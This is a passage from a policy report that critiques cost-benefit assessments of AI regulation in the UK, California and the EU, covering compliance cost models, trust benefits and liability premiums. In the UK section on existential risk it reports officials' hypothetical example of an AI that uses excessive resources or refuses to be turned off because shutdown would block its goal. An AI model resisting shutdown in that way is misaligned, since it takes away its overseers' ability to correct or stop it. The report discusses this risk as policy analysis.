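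The baseline has a smaller inconsistency. DSIT assumes that firms selling AI to the EU will have to comply with the AI Act whatever the UK does, yet its estimate for option 3 includes the full cost to these firms of complying with nearly identical British rules.

Options 1 and 2 have no list of required tasks, so officials could not estimate compliance costs directly. They assumed that a business that responds to the principles would spend about £3,700 per high-risk system, 10 percent of what the EU rules would cost it. They also guessed how many businesses would respond: half of AI businesses and 5 percent of adopters under option 1, and 80 percent of AI businesses and 10 percent of adopters under option 2. On these assumptions, compliance costs £8.9 million in 2023 under option 1 and £16.7 million under option 2. For a small AI business, the total direct cost of option 2 in that year is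 about £1,000.

DSIT estimates that reading the white paper will cost a small AI business £109. It assumes that one employee will read the 60 pages at three minutes a page, at a labour cost of £36.45 an hour. DSIT calls this a minimum because it excludes training and legal advice. For option 2, it assumes that 61 regulators have an average of 300 staff each and would increase their staffing by 0.3 percent, and it adds 50 people for the central team. At £106,000 per person plus a 10 percent allowance for optimism, this comes to £12.2 million a year, of which the central team accounts for £5.8 million.

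The lost profit is more questionable. DSIT expects option 3 to put about 110 AI firms out of business because the rules would ban their products. These firms have average revenue of £3.4 million and a profit margin of 10 percent, so the loss is £37.1 million a year. (Options 1 and 2 contain no bans, but DSIT assumes that more active enforcement of existing law would close a tenth as many firms.) If the regulator stops a company from selling AI that manipulates children, DSIT counts the company's lost profit as a cost to society. It acknowledges that consumers gain from such bans, but it gives the gain only a rating, not a monetary value. The £483.7 million in the table for option 3 therefore includes the profit lost to bans but not the benefit to consumers.

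The assessment also omits some costs of regulation. DSIT did not put a monetary value on the effect of higher AI prices on consumers, and it left out the effect on trade, though it estimated that regulation could reduce AI exports by up to £480 million a year.

### Assumptions without evidence

DSIT lists its main assumptions and rates its confidence in each as green, amber or red. Four of the cost assumptions are red, with the note "No evidence to support this estimate":

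- the 10 percent scaling of EU costs;
- the share of AI businesses that take action;
- the share of adopters that take action;
- the 50 percent discount on costs for adopters.

DSIT is admirably frank that these inputs are unsupported assumptions. The whole compliance cost depends on them, and compliance makes up just over half the cost of option 2. DSIT explains that it included the numbers partly to demonstrate its proposed method, and that it wanted the consultation to supply better ones. Readers who see "−£351.1 million" on the summary page, to one decimal place, could easily miss these caveats.

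The sensitivity analysis changes some of the inputs and recalculates the net present values.

| Assumption changed | Option 1 (£m) | Option 2 (£m) | Option 3 (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −167.6 | −351.1 | −7,510.1 |
| Fewer businesses take action | −108.0 | −260.6 | −4,354.2 |
| More businesses take action | −338.8 | −519.2 | −10,537.3 |
| Twice as many AI systems per firm | −274.9 | −553.0 | −14,174.1 |
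| High-risk share of 33%, not 8% | −398.8 | −785.9 | −21,861.1 |
| Smaller effect of trust on demand | −199.3 | −382.8 | −7,559.1 |
| Larger effect of trust on demand | −81.9 | −265.4 | −7,379.0 |

No test gives any option a positive result or changes the ranking. DSIT did not vary the 10 percent scaling, which is odd because no evidence supports that assumption, but varying it would not change the ranking either. If businesses under option 2 spent as much per system as the EU rules would cost them, compliance would cost about £2 billion, less than a third of the figure for option 3.

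The cost estimates are far less reliable than the ranking of the options. DSIT varies one group of assumptions at a time, but its model multiplies them together. If it assumed more businesses taking action, twice as many systems and the higher share of high-risk systems all at once, option 3's compliance cost would be about £61 billion. That figure is not credible, but the central estimate comes from the same formula.

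In its tests, DSIT also ran only a high case for the number of systems and for the high-risk share. The 33 percent figure comes from a survey in which a third of responding firms thought the EU might classify them as high-risk. Officials said they tested only a higher number of systems because they thought they were more likely to have underestimated it. They then cited the uncertainty about business costs as a reason not to choose option 3.

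The same argument could apply equally to the lighter options, because officials concede that option 2 "may not fully address all the risks associated with AI" and it is uncertain how much harm would remain. DSIT did not test for this because it had no figure for harm that it could vary.

### The price of trust

The assessment puts a monetary value on only one benefit, the extra demand for AI from people who trust it more. Frontier Economics designed the method. Experts estimated that options 1 and 2 would each raise public trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and that option 3 would raise it by 0.08 points because of its bans and mandatory checks.

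DSIT takes 40 percent of that change, because only two of the five kinds of risk that matter to buyers in the research literature, social risk and security risk, relate to AI regulation. It multiplies the result by 0.12, a coefficient that links perceived risk to people's intention to buy. It then applies this to the expected revenue of UK AI businesses in 2023 and counts a tenth of the extra revenue as profit:

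0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% ≈ £2.7 million

A second calculation assumes that people who trust AI more will share more data, which makes AI firms more productive. It adds £0.1 million. Over ten years the two effects come to £35.9 million for options 1 and 2.

The revenue figure is the best-supported input. Frontier Economics started from the £16.7 billion that UK businesses spent on AI technology in 2020, removed 40 percent for in-house development and 22 percent of the rest for imports, and projected the remainder forward. DSIT rates the change in trust and the coefficient red. The coefficient comes from research on online shopping, and DSIT calls it a weak assumption. The calculation also seems to mix units, because it treats a rise of 0.0024 points on a scale of buying intentions as a 0.24 percent rise in sales. With other plausible inputs, DSIT's estimate of the ten-year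 benefit of option 2 ranges from £4.2 million to £121.6 million.

A deeper problem is that the £2.7 million benefit depends on how much people trust AI, not on how safe it is. A rule would be credited with the full amount if it persuaded people to trust AI without making it any safer, and preventing serious accidents would add nothing if nobody noticed.

Frontier Economics concluded that greater trust could "significantly mitigate" the costs of regulation, but stressed that the evidence was limited. In DSIT's totals, the benefit from greater trust offsets only 9 percent of the cost of option 2 and less than 1 percent of the cost of option 3. The difference is probably because Frontier Economics measured changes in AI firms' revenue, whereas DSIT counted only a tenth of revenue as profit and compared that profit with costs that fall mainly on other businesses.

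DSIT also made a rough estimate of a benefit from preventing harm, in a case study on discrimination. It started from a 2018 estimate, by the Centre for Economics and Business Research, that workplace discrimination costs the UK economy £127 billion. It then supposed that AI is responsible for 1 percent of this and that regulation could prevent a tenth of AI's share:

£127 billion × 1% × 10% = £127 million

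DSIT rounds this to £100 million and leaves it out of the totals. According to a footnote, the 2018 report was no longer available online, so officials could not tell what period the £127 billion covered. The sign of the government's headline result could depend on that period. If the benefit is £100 million a year, ten years of it are worth about £830 million at a discount rate of 3.5 percent, more than twice the loss on option 2. If it is a one-off £100 million, option 2 still loses about £250 million.

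DSIT had reasons for keeping the estimate separate from the totals, since the 1 percent and the 10 percent are guesses and the case study does not distinguish between the options. But it was inconsistent, because the guesses about how many businesses would respond to voluntary principles have no better support, and DSIT included them in the totals.

DSIT also left a third rough estimate out of the benefits it counted. Forecasts of UK spending on AI and AI-related staff in 2025 ranged from £119 billion in the central case to £139 billion in an optimistic one. Officials suggested that clearer regulation might close 10 to 20 percent of that gap, adding £2 billion to £4 billion of spending a year. Spending is not a benefit in itself, and much of it would be wages. But if a tenth were profit, the share assumed in the trust calculation, the benefit would be £200 million to £400 million a year,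 roughly 75 to 150 times the £2.7 million that DSIT counted.

### Existential risk as an externality

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, and economists regard it as a standard reason for government intervention. In section 3d, DSIT describes two kinds of externality from AI. The first comes from present systems and includes political polarisation, price discrimination and the environmental impact of training large models. The second is the "existential impacts" that the future development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could impose on third parties. DSIT uses AGI to mean systems that can solve problems in any field that requires human-level intelligence. In a footnote, DSIT defines existential risks as those that "could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse".

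Officials outline two ways this could happen. Someone could program an AI to do something devastating, or an AI with a beneficial goal could develop a destructive method of achieving it, such as using excessive resources or refusing to be turned off because shutdown would interfere with its goal. Officials note that many experts expect AGI at some point but disagree widely about when, and that it could also bring large benefits to future generations. They conclude that it is sensible to build the capacity to regulate these risks.

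The official UK assessment states that AI could end human civilisation and gives this as part of the economic case for regulation, which goes well beyond the Commission's workshop robot. Frontier Economics also mentions existential risk, in a footnote about a 2017 warning from Elon Musk.

The assessment does not mention AGI again, including in the benefits, the sensitivity analysis or the metrics for judging whether the policy works. The next part, on current and future harms, discusses deepfakes, addictive recommendation systems and pricing algorithms that learn to collude. The benefits table has a single row for reduced risk and harm, rated low for option 1, medium for option 2 and high for option 3.

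That row comes under benefits to consumers, and the table's other headings are direct and indirect benefits to businesses. The table has no row for third parties, although DSIT defines an externality as something that affects them. It has no obvious place for a death caused by an AI system that the victim had never bought or used. In this report's terms, DSIT named catastrophic harm but did not bound or value it.

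Officials mention a serious accident at one other point, when they explain the benefits of trust. They note that poor regulation makes a "serious negative event involving AI" more likely, and they treat such an event as a commercial risk because it could lead to boycotts and weaker demand.

The ratings are also hard to connect to AGI. Option 3 gets a high rating, but it copies a 2021 draft that regulates particular uses of AI. DSIT criticises that draft elsewhere because it predates ChatGPT and "is not set-up to deal with these types of issues". Option 2's central team, with its work on monitoring and future risks, is probably the part of the package most relevant to AGI. Because a single rating covers all kinds of harm, it cannot show how the options compare on catastrophic risk alone, where option 2 might have scored higher than option 3, or all three might have scored close to zero.

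### Reasons for not quantifying harm

DSIT gives several reasons for not quantifying harm. AI risks are numerous and depend on context. Many of the harms, such as bias, are not financial, and the research literature has no monetary values for them. No country had regulated AI long enough for anyone to evaluate the results. The technology changes quickly, officials cannot easily run trials, and the effects of the preferred option would depend on what dozens of regulators later decided to do. Frontier Economics likewise found that it was "not possible, at the moment" to quantify the benefits of preventing harm, and it warned readers not to judge the options on the quantified effects alone.

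The variety of harms is a good argument against a single total, but officials could still have estimated the cost of a few major ones separately. The claim about bias is hard to reconcile with the case study, which relies on an estimate of the cost of discrimination. The case study also cites the scale tribunals use to compensate people for injury to feelings, which runs from £900 for a minor incident to £42,900 for some of the more serious ones.

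The lack of evidence on how well regulation works is a much stronger reason. An analyst who knew exactly how much harm AI causes would still need to know how much of it each option would prevent. But the same lack of evidence affects the cost estimates, because how much businesses spend in response to the principles also depends on what regulators do. DSIT estimated that spending anyway, using assumptions it rated red. If an unsupported figure of 10 percent was good enough to demonstrate a method for estimating costs, one would also have been good enough for harm.

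These reasons apply more strongly to AGI, because experts disagree about timing as well as probability. Officials could still have included a break-even figure for each option, or at least a separate row for existential risk.

DSIT argues instead that the government can learn as it goes. Option 2 is meant to have the central team watch for gaps and the government change the law when it finds one. DSIT accepts that legislation would lag behind new risks, but judges the delay "on balance acceptable" because rigid rules written too early could do damage. It adds that the British parliamentary system can pass laws quickly by international standards.

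This is a good argument for harms that start small, such as biased hiring software, because regulators can detect the problem, Parliament can act, and the people affected can receive compensation. The argument is weak for the harm in section 3d, because no one can legislate after an extinction. It would hold for catastrophic risk only if clear warning signs appeared early enough for Parliament to respond. DSIT does not discuss whether they would, although its example of a system that refuses to be turned off suggests that the last warning could come too late.

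### After the consultation

The summary sheet gives a reference number from the Regulatory Policy Committee, but the space for the Committee's opinion is blank. The published version also contains numerical errors, which do not affect the conclusions. It prints the net present value for business under option 2 as "−£2.1.6m", where the tables imply about −£219.5 million, and one of the changes in the sensitivity analysis is off by £9 million.

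The government replied to the consultation in February 2024 with DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which has an annex summarising evidence on the impact assessment. In the meantime, it had hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. In the response, the government said it would keep relying on existing regulators, announced £10 million to improve their AI skills, and promised to consult on a register of AI risks across the economy.

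The government's position on the most capable models, however, had changed. In the response, it made a case for binding requirements on the small number of organisations that develop "highly capable general-purpose AI systems", and said it expected every country to need some mandatory measures eventually. It set no date, saying it would "legislate when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", once it better understood the risks.

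None of the options assessed in 2023 resembles this idea. Option 3 would have covered every AI business and about 229,000 adopters, whereas the new idea might cover a few companies. If it applied to ten developers and each spent £10 million a year on it, the cost over ten years would be about £830 million, roughly a ninth of the cost of option 3. Each developer would still be spending several hundred times the £37,000 that DSIT assumed for a high-risk system. The £7.5 billion loss was estimated for a different policy, so it does not measure the cost of regulating frontier AI.

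The benefits would also be different. Rules for so few companies can have little effect on biased hiring tools or pricing software in the wider economy, so the case for them has to rest mostly on reducing severe risks from advanced models. An assessment that used the 2023 method would count the developers' costs and a small gain in public trust, but it would mention the rules' main purpose only as a word in a table.

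In March 2026 the UK's science and culture departments published an assessment on copyright and AI, after commissioning a cost-benefit analysis extending to 2035. The main difficulty in that assessment is that a copyright exception can transfer income from authors and musicians to AI developers, and analysts have to separate such transfers from changes in the total. The 2023 assessment had little of this problem because most of its costs were real spending on staff and paperwork. Its greatest uncertainty was about harm to people outside the market.

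## California's economic model of its automated decision rules

In 2024, California's privacy regulator proposed rules on cybersecurity and automated decisions in a single package. Officials in Brussels and London had almost no records of past losses from AI, but the FBI collects reports of what cybercrime costs its victims. The economists who assessed California's package could therefore value one large benefit, avoided cybercrime, but they credited all of it to the rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments and none to the rules on automated decisions.

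The regulator is the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020 to enforce the state's consumer privacy act. Its package required many businesses to complete a cybersecurity audit every year, and to write a risk assessment before certain uses of personal information, such as selling it or training some kinds of AI on it. A business that used automated technology for a "significant decision", such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan, would have to notify people beforehand and explain on request how it had used the technology in their case. It would also have to let them opt out, unless an exception applied, such as one for businesses that let people appeal to a qualified person. The package also updated the existing privacy rules.

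Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the effects for 2027 to 2036 in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. They came from the consultancy Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and from California State University, Sacramento.

### From 52,326 businesses to $3.5 billion

The cost estimate is a unit-cost model, which requires a count of the businesses affected. The privacy act covers businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million, as well as smaller ones that either trade in the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households or get half their revenue from such trade. No database lists these businesses, so the economists inferred revenue from payroll data and found 24,667 businesses above the revenue threshold. They then added all 27,659 smaller businesses in industries where trading that much data was plausible, for a total of 52,326.

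This estimate is probably far too high. The economists acknowledge that leaving out businesses with fewer than five employees would cut the number of small businesses from about 27,000 to 5,541. However, they excluded companies with no physical presence in California, which lowers the estimate.

Industry experts supplied the hours and rates for the audits. A business with revenue below $100 million would need 750 hours at $75 an hour, or $56,250, while one with revenue above $1 billion would need 1,250 hours at $290, or $362,500. Businesses that already used a recognised security framework would pay 30 percent less.

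The baseline affects the cost estimate for risk assessments most. A full assessment can occupy several employees for months, but the economists assumed that existing law already required businesses to weigh the benefits and harms of using personal data. They therefore counted only 120 hours of organising and record-keeping, at a cost of $6,768.

The economists assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day for 60 working days on compliance with the automated decision rules. They based this mostly on their "own understanding" of what the rules added to existing law. Nobody knew how many businesses used the technology for significant decisions, so the economists estimated the first-year cost if 25, 50 or 100 percent of covered businesses did. The estimates ranged from $358 million to $1.43 billion, and the economists averaged them to get $835 million.

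| Part of the package | Businesses | First-year cost per business | First-year total | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to existing rules | 52,326 | about $7,000 on average | $369 million | $0.4 billion |
| Cybersecurity audits | 25,167 | $39,375–362,500 | $2,051 million | $6.2 billion |
| Risk assessments | 13,082–52,326 | $6,768 | $207 million | $0.6 billion |
| Automated decisions | 13,082–52,326 | $21,874–32,810 | $835 million | $2.5 billion |
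| All parts | | | $3.5 billion | $9.7 billion |

The widely quoted $3.5 billion is therefore a correct first-year total for the package, but the automated decision rules account for only 24 percent of it. The economists expected yearly costs after the first year to fall gradually from 30 to 15 percent of the first-year amount, except for the updates, which have no continuing cost. The ten-year column uses a straight-line decline and no discounting.

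### Valuing avoided cybercrime

To estimate benefits, Behnke and colleagues started from the losses that Californians reported to the FBI between 2016 and 2023 for seven types of cybercrime, including ransomware, identity theft and data breaches. They projected these losses to 2036 and multiplied them by five, because the FBI had found that only about 20 percent of one ransomware group's victims reported the crime. They then assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6 percent of the losses:

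2027: $2.4 billion × 5 × 12.6% ≈ $1.5 billion

2036: $105.2 billion × 5 × 12.6% ≈ $66.3 billion

The benefits average $18.6 billion a year and the costs about $1 billion. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024), benefits already exceed costs in the second year, at $2.2 billion compared with $900 million.

The projection is very hard to believe. Reported losses grow by about 52 percent a year, and by 2036 the seven crimes cost almost 50 times what Californians reported for all internet crime in 2023. After the multiplication by five, the implied loss is $526 billion a year, close to a tenth of the state's economy. Part of the problem is that the economists divided total growth by the number of years and, judging by the results, then compounded that rate. If losses triple in seven years, this method gives a rate of 29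 percent a year, which compounds to nearly a sixfold increase over the same period.

The figure of 12.6 percent comes from an IBM survey of organisations around the world that had suffered data breaches. Those with a high level of non-compliance with security rules had costs that much above the average. This correlation is between non-compliance and the cost of each breach, so it is weak evidence of how many breaches an audit would prevent. The economists applied it to crimes as different as ransomware and the hijacking of phone numbers.

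They also credited businesses that would write only a risk assessment with the same 12.6 percent reduction as businesses that would pay for a full audit. This roughly doubled the estimated benefit for 2027, from $734 million to $1.5 billion. It also relies on the kind of inconsistent baseline described earlier. If existing law already makes businesses do most of the analysis in a risk assessment, the new requirement adds little cost, but it should not prevent much additional crime either.

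This choice distorted the comparison with other options. One of the weaker alternatives for audits would have exempted only about 500 data brokers, but its estimated benefit was $720 million, less than half that of the full package, because the economists stopped counting the businesses that would write only risk assessments. A stricter package would have cost $6.4 billion in the first year instead of $3.5 billion, but its estimated benefits were the same because the method could not measure any gain from stricter rules once every covered business was counted.

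Still, the audits and risk assessments could be worthwhile under much more modest assumptions. The whole package would break even by preventing about 0.7 percent of the projected losses. If losses stay at their 2027 level, it would have to prevent about 8 percent, and it is much harder to be confident that it would.

The economists could use the FBI data as a starting point for estimating the size of the harm, but, as in the UK, the data didn't show how much of that harm the rules would prevent.

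### No value for the automated decision rules

Behnke and colleagues found no data that would let them put a monetary value on any benefit of the automated decision rules, so they described the benefits only in words. They wrote that people would know more about decisions that affected them, employers would discover discriminatory hiring software, and consumers could avoid prices based on their personal profiles.

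The economists quantified only the costs of the automated decision rules, about $2.5 billion over ten years. The agency presented these rules in a package with about $186 billion in benefits from reduced cybercrime over the same period, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the economists had found the AI rules highly profitable for California.

California has about 39 million residents, so the automated decision rules would break even if they were worth roughly $6.50 a year to each resident. That does not seem like much, since someone who is wrongly refused a job or a mortgage can lose thousands of dollars. Whether the rules would break even depends on how often they would prevent such mistakes, which nobody estimated.

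### The statewide model

The economists next entered the direct costs and benefits into BEAR, a computable general equilibrium model of the California economy. Such a model is a system of equations for households, businesses and government in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. BEAR divides the economy into 50 sectors. The economists first ran it without the rules, using the state's official growth forecasts as the baseline. They then ran it with the compliance costs assigned to the affected sectors and the avoided losses credited to the people and businesses that would benefit, and calculated the difference between the two runs.

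| Change from the baseline | 2027 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | −$31 billion | +$257 billion |
| Gross state product | −$27 billion | +$280 billion |
| Jobs | −98,000 | +241,000 |
| State tax revenue | −$2.7 billion | +$6.1 billion |

In the model, compliance costs reduce profits, which lowers investment, and in turn output and employment. Later, savings from reduced cybercrime raise incomes and spending, much of it on services that employ many people. Because these effects lag, the largest job loss, 126,000, comes in 2030, when the estimated benefits are already six times the costs.

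In its comments on the assessment, the California Department of Finance (2024) generally agreed with the method but questioned several results. The economists had called the initial fall in investment "small", although it was 5.5 percent of all investment in the state. They had also not explained why investment would later rise by nearly 36 percent, even in sectors that the rules did not touch. Their percentages for tax revenue implied that California collects about $2 trillion a year, several times the actual amount. State product had averaged about 16 times tax revenue in recent years, but in the projections that multiple went from about 10 to 46 without explanation. The department also asked which industries would lose the jobs.

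A first-year cost of $3.5 billion, partly offset by $1.5 billion in benefits, seems far too small to reduce investment by $31 billion. The $257 billion increase in 2036 is nearly four times that year's avoided losses, which are themselves implausible. This kind of model is useful for tracing which sectors gain and lose, but it adds no evidence about whether the rules work, and here it magnified errors in its inputs. The economists also ran it only for whole packages, so the job figures don't show the separate effect of the automated decision rules.

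Finance required the agency to include the comments and any responses in the public rulemaking file. A version of the assessment dated October 2024 followed. In November, critics were still quoting a first-year cost of $3.5 billion.

### How the estimate fell by half

The agency published a much narrower draft in May 2025 and adopted it unchanged after a second round of comments. The package took effect for businesses in January 2026, according to *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025), a guide from the privacy think tank FPF. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the automated decision rules, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*.

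The new draft no longer referred to artificial intelligence. According to the law firm Metaverse Law, the revisions also removed first-party advertising from the automated decision rules and shortened the list of activities that trigger a risk assessment. The definition of a significant decision narrowed too. The 2024 version included insurance and essential goods such as groceries and fuel, while Metaverse Law lists only finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare for the approved rules.

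With these changes, the agency's ten-year cost estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The agency attributed the whole reduction to the narrower scope.

Narrower rules on AI and risk assessments cannot explain the whole $4.9 billion drop in estimated cost. By the 2024 method, the cybersecurity audits alone would cost about $6.2 billion over ten years, which is more than the new total for the entire package. Deleting every other part of the package would have saved only $3.5 billion, so the estimate for the audits must have fallen by at least $1.4 billion. Yet the final criteria in Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* are nearly the same as those of 2024.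 Later deadlines for the first audits, a real change in the rules, could account for the decrease. So could a change in method, such as counting fewer businesses or assuming fewer hours per audit. The two totals are not enough to determine how much each contributed, or how much cheaper the automated decision rules became.

The model included no monetary value for the benefits of the automated decision rules, so any cut to the rules improved the measured result. Dropping insurance decisions from the rules, for example, lowers compliance costs without reducing any measured benefit, even if some people would have valued the protection highly.

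### Objections from business and privacy groups

Business groups thought the original estimate was too low. CMC (2024), a critique published by the business association CalChamber, objected that the economists had counted only wages and payments to contractors and ignored how consumers and businesses would respond to the rules. For instance, advertising may bring in less money if many people opt out of profiling.

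This objection is strongest for the cybersecurity audits. The economists priced the hours needed to complete an audit, but an audit prevents crime only if the business then fixes the weaknesses it finds. They counted the benefit of those fixes but not the cost, although they quoted an industry expert who said that audit findings often lead to "considerable investment". They also almost certainly counted too many businesses, so it is unclear whether their estimate of the total cost is too high or too low.

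The economists had a partial answer on lost revenue. The rules would forbid a business to use personal data where the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits, but the economists considered such use already illegal under laws against unfair trade practices, so they assigned no cost to the ban. That reasoning works only if the rules restate existing law. CalChamber (2025) argued more broadly that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. To the extent that CalChamber was right, some of the costs that the economists placed in the baseline should be attributed to the rules.

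In its statement of reasons for the rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency defended their benefits without estimating them in dollars. It argued that businesses process personal information on a scale and in ways that people cannot see, that this has harmed consumers, and that people are poor judges of such risks. Its most concrete concession to business was the narrower draft.

Privacy groups were more concerned with whether the new duties would work. *Assessing the Assessments* (2025), a report from the advocacy group EPIC, called for risk assessments that hold businesses to account in practice. There is some reason for this concern in the agency's fiscal estimate, which budgeted half of one analyst's time to handle about 77,000 submissions a year, or around 45 seconds each. Businesses that expect so little scrutiny may treat the paperwork as a formality, in which case the benefits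 would be much smaller than the economists assumed.

### Catastrophic harm

Behnke and colleagues did not discuss catastrophic harm, so it counts as omitted. This is reasonable for the automated decision rules, because a lender's scoring software can ruin someone's finances but is very unlikely to cause mass deaths, and opt-out rights would do little to stop a catastrophe. The 2024 draft would also have required a risk assessment before a business used personal information to train certain AI systems, including generative models, but that assessment would have covered risks to privacy, not what the finished model might be able to do. SB 1047 and SB 53, California's bills on frontier AI, addressed catastrophic harm directly but received only budget estimates.

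The omission is harder to defend for the cybersecurity audits. A single attack that shut down hospitals or payment systems across the state could be far worse than anything in the FBI's records for 2016 to 2023, and better security at thousands of businesses might make such an attack less likely or easier to recover from. Behnke and colleagues projected a steady trend in ordinary crimes, which excludes such an event. Yet their baseline implies that cybercrime losses in California will exceed half a trillion dollars a year by 2036. They treated this as routine growth, although losses on that scale would count as catastrophic under most definitions.

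## The EU assessments of AI liability and product liability

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives on liability, the law that decides who pays after something has caused harm. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to prove that someone's fault caused the harm. The revised Product Liability Directive extended strict liability to software, so that producers pay for damage from defective software even if they were not at fault. Each proposal had its own impact assessment.

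Someone who sues over another person's fault normally has to prove the damage, the fault and the causal link between them. AI can make this very hard. In one of the Commission's examples, an autonomous cleaning robot harms someone. The cause could be a dirty sensor, flawed training data, a missed update, a cyberattack, or a supervisor who did not react to a distress signal. A victim who cannot identify the cause may not know whom to sue.

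The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022) on the AI Liability Directive lists two main remedies: access to evidence about high-risk AI and a "presumption of causality". If a company withheld relevant records, a court could presume the facts the victim hoped to prove with them. If the company had broken safety requirements in the AI Act, the court could presume that the breach caused the damage. The company could try to rebut either presumption.

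### Three options for AI liability

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on AI liability compares three options. Option 1 would ease the burden of proof. Option 2 would add strict liability for professional operators of especially risky AI, such as autonomous vehicles or drones, and might also require them to buy insurance. Option 3, which the Commission preferred, would ease the burden of proof immediately and reconsider strict liability after five years.

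| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra insurance premiums per year | €5.35–16.1 million | €8.89–26.82 million, or €12.44–37.57 million with compulsory insurance | As option 1 |
| Victim's saving on experts, per case | about €2,000 | about €2,500 | As option 1 |
| Defendant's extra cost, per case | €200–1,600 | €100–1,500 | As option 1 |
| Total score | 24 | 21 | 24 |

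For the baseline, officials looked ten years ahead and assumed that the EU would adopt the AI Act and new rules on machinery and general product safety. They expected these laws to reduce accidents but had no estimate of how much. They also expected some member states to write their own AI liability rules, so companies would face different laws in each country. Most of the kinds of AI that worried them were not yet on the market, so there were no court cases to learn from.

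The scores come from six criteria, each rated from −5 to +5. Every option got a 4 for efficiency, although premiums would rise more than twice as much under option 2 with compulsory insurance as under option 1. Option 2 lost its three points on legal certainty, coherence and proportionality, largely because nobody yet knew which AI systems would be risky enough to need strict liability. The monetary estimates therefore had almost no influence on the ranking. Options 1 and 3 tied, and officials chose between them on political grounds. Option 3 went some way towards the European Parliament's 2020 request for strict liability without imposing it on the businesses that opposed it.

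### From easier claims to higher premiums

If victims win more cases, insurers pay out more and charge more. Officials used this link to estimate the cost to companies. They started from the €42 billion that Europeans paid for general liability insurance in 2019, and assumed that AI accounted for the same share of premiums as of the economy. In the high case, the AI market was worth €10.737 billion in an economy of €14 trillion:

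€42 billion × (€10.737 billion / €14,000 billion) ≈ €32.2 million

They then doubled this figure because insurers with little accident data would add a safety margin. They kept only a third of it, since in the other cases the facts would be clear or strict liability would already apply. They assumed that easier proof would raise the remaining premiums by 15 percent, and multiplied by five to allow for growth in the AI market up to 2025:

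€32.2 million × 2 × 1/3 × 15% × 5 ≈ €16.1 million a year

The European Commission misprints AI's share of the economy as 0.007 percent. The correct value is 0.077 percent, and the euro figures are based on it.

In this calculation, only the premium total and the size of the economy are reasonably firm. The 15 percent is a judgement, which officials kept low because the directive created no new grounds for liability and national courts often had similar tools already, although it was uncertain whether judges would use them for AI. The first step also assumes that a euro of AI business creates as much liability as a euro of any other business, which may overstate the liability for translation software and greatly understate it for self-driving lorries.

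The result is also surprisingly small given the directive's purpose. If premiums rise because insurers pay more claims, insured companies would pay victims at most about €16 million more each year across the EU, enough for 160 awards of €100,000. Either AI was going to leave few victims without compensation by 2025, or officials underestimated the premiums.

### From legal certainty to market growth

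On the benefit side, officials expected companies to sell more AI across borders if they could predict their liability, and consumers to buy more if they trusted the law to compensate them. A supporting study by the consultancy Deloitte estimated how much of the AI market legal uncertainty and diverging national rules would affect in 2025. Officials assumed that the directive would increase the value of that part by 5 percent:

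Low: €10.204 billion × 5% ≈ €510 million

High: €21.342 billion × 5% ≈ €1.07 billion

These are the sources of the published range of €500 million to €1.1 billion. The weak point is the 5 percent figure, which officials took from Deloitte's estimate of a 5 to 7 percent increase in cross-border trade for six uses of AI, including drones, warehouse robots and medical diagnosis. They applied the bottom of that range to all affected sales in every sector. Deloitte had also assumed a package that included some strict liability, which the preferred option postponed. The Commission acknowledged both differences but argued that most of the gain came from legal certainty, which easing the burden of proof would also provide.

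Most of this market value, like most of the extra AI spending in the British assessment, is not a net benefit. British officials counted a tenth of that spending as profit. If the same share of the market value were a net benefit, it would be about €51 million to €107 million, still well above the estimated increase in premiums. On the same assumption, an increase in sales of less than 1 percent would cover the premiums. On these figures, the directive's benefits would probably have exceeded its costs, but only if it increased legal certainty at all, and the evidence for that was mostly surveys and expert opinion.

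The Commission's research centre also modelled robot vacuum cleaners and found that total welfare would rise by €30 million to €54 million from that product alone. The European Parliament's research service had earlier suggested that EU action on AI liability could be worth €54.8 billion by 2030, or €498.8 billion including effects such as fewer accidents and better health. The Commission again left the Parliament's figures out of its own estimates, this time because the researchers had not tied them to any particular set of rules.

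### Transfers and net costs

The European Commission treats compensation as redistribution, because the company loses what the injured person gains. It therefore assumes that "damage and compensation offset one another in absolute economic terms". It applies the same principle to several of its other figures.

| Effect | Estimate | Effect on society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation moves from companies to victims | None | Mostly a transfer |
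| Premiums rise | €5.35–16.1 million a year | Mostly a transfer, except insurers' running costs |
| Victims spend less on experts and defendants spend more | Victims save €2,000, defendants spend €200–1,600 | Net saving of €400–1,800 per case |
| AI sales grow | €500 million–1.1 billion in 2025 | A gain, but much smaller than the sales |
| Companies take more care | None | A net gain if the care costs less than the harm avoided |

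Adding the extra compensation to the extra premiums would count much of the same money twice. The saving on experts is genuine, because a developer can usually explain its own system more cheaply than an outsider can. It is based on lawyers' estimates that a victim spends €4,149 more on technical experts when AI is involved. But officials could not work out a total because they had no estimate of the number of cases, and the figure leaves out people who currently do not sue.

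Officials did not estimate the most important effect for safety, which is that companies take more care. They expected that making claims easier to bring would encourage companies to follow the AI Act and prevent harm, and they described this as an indirect social impact. Compensation is fair to victims but does not undo their injuries, so most of liability's value to society depends on the accidents it prevents.

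### Strict liability for software

The 1985 Product Liability Directive made producers strictly liable for defective products, but Europeans disagreed about whether software was a product. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2022), it was also unclear who would be liable for a defective update or machine learning algorithm.

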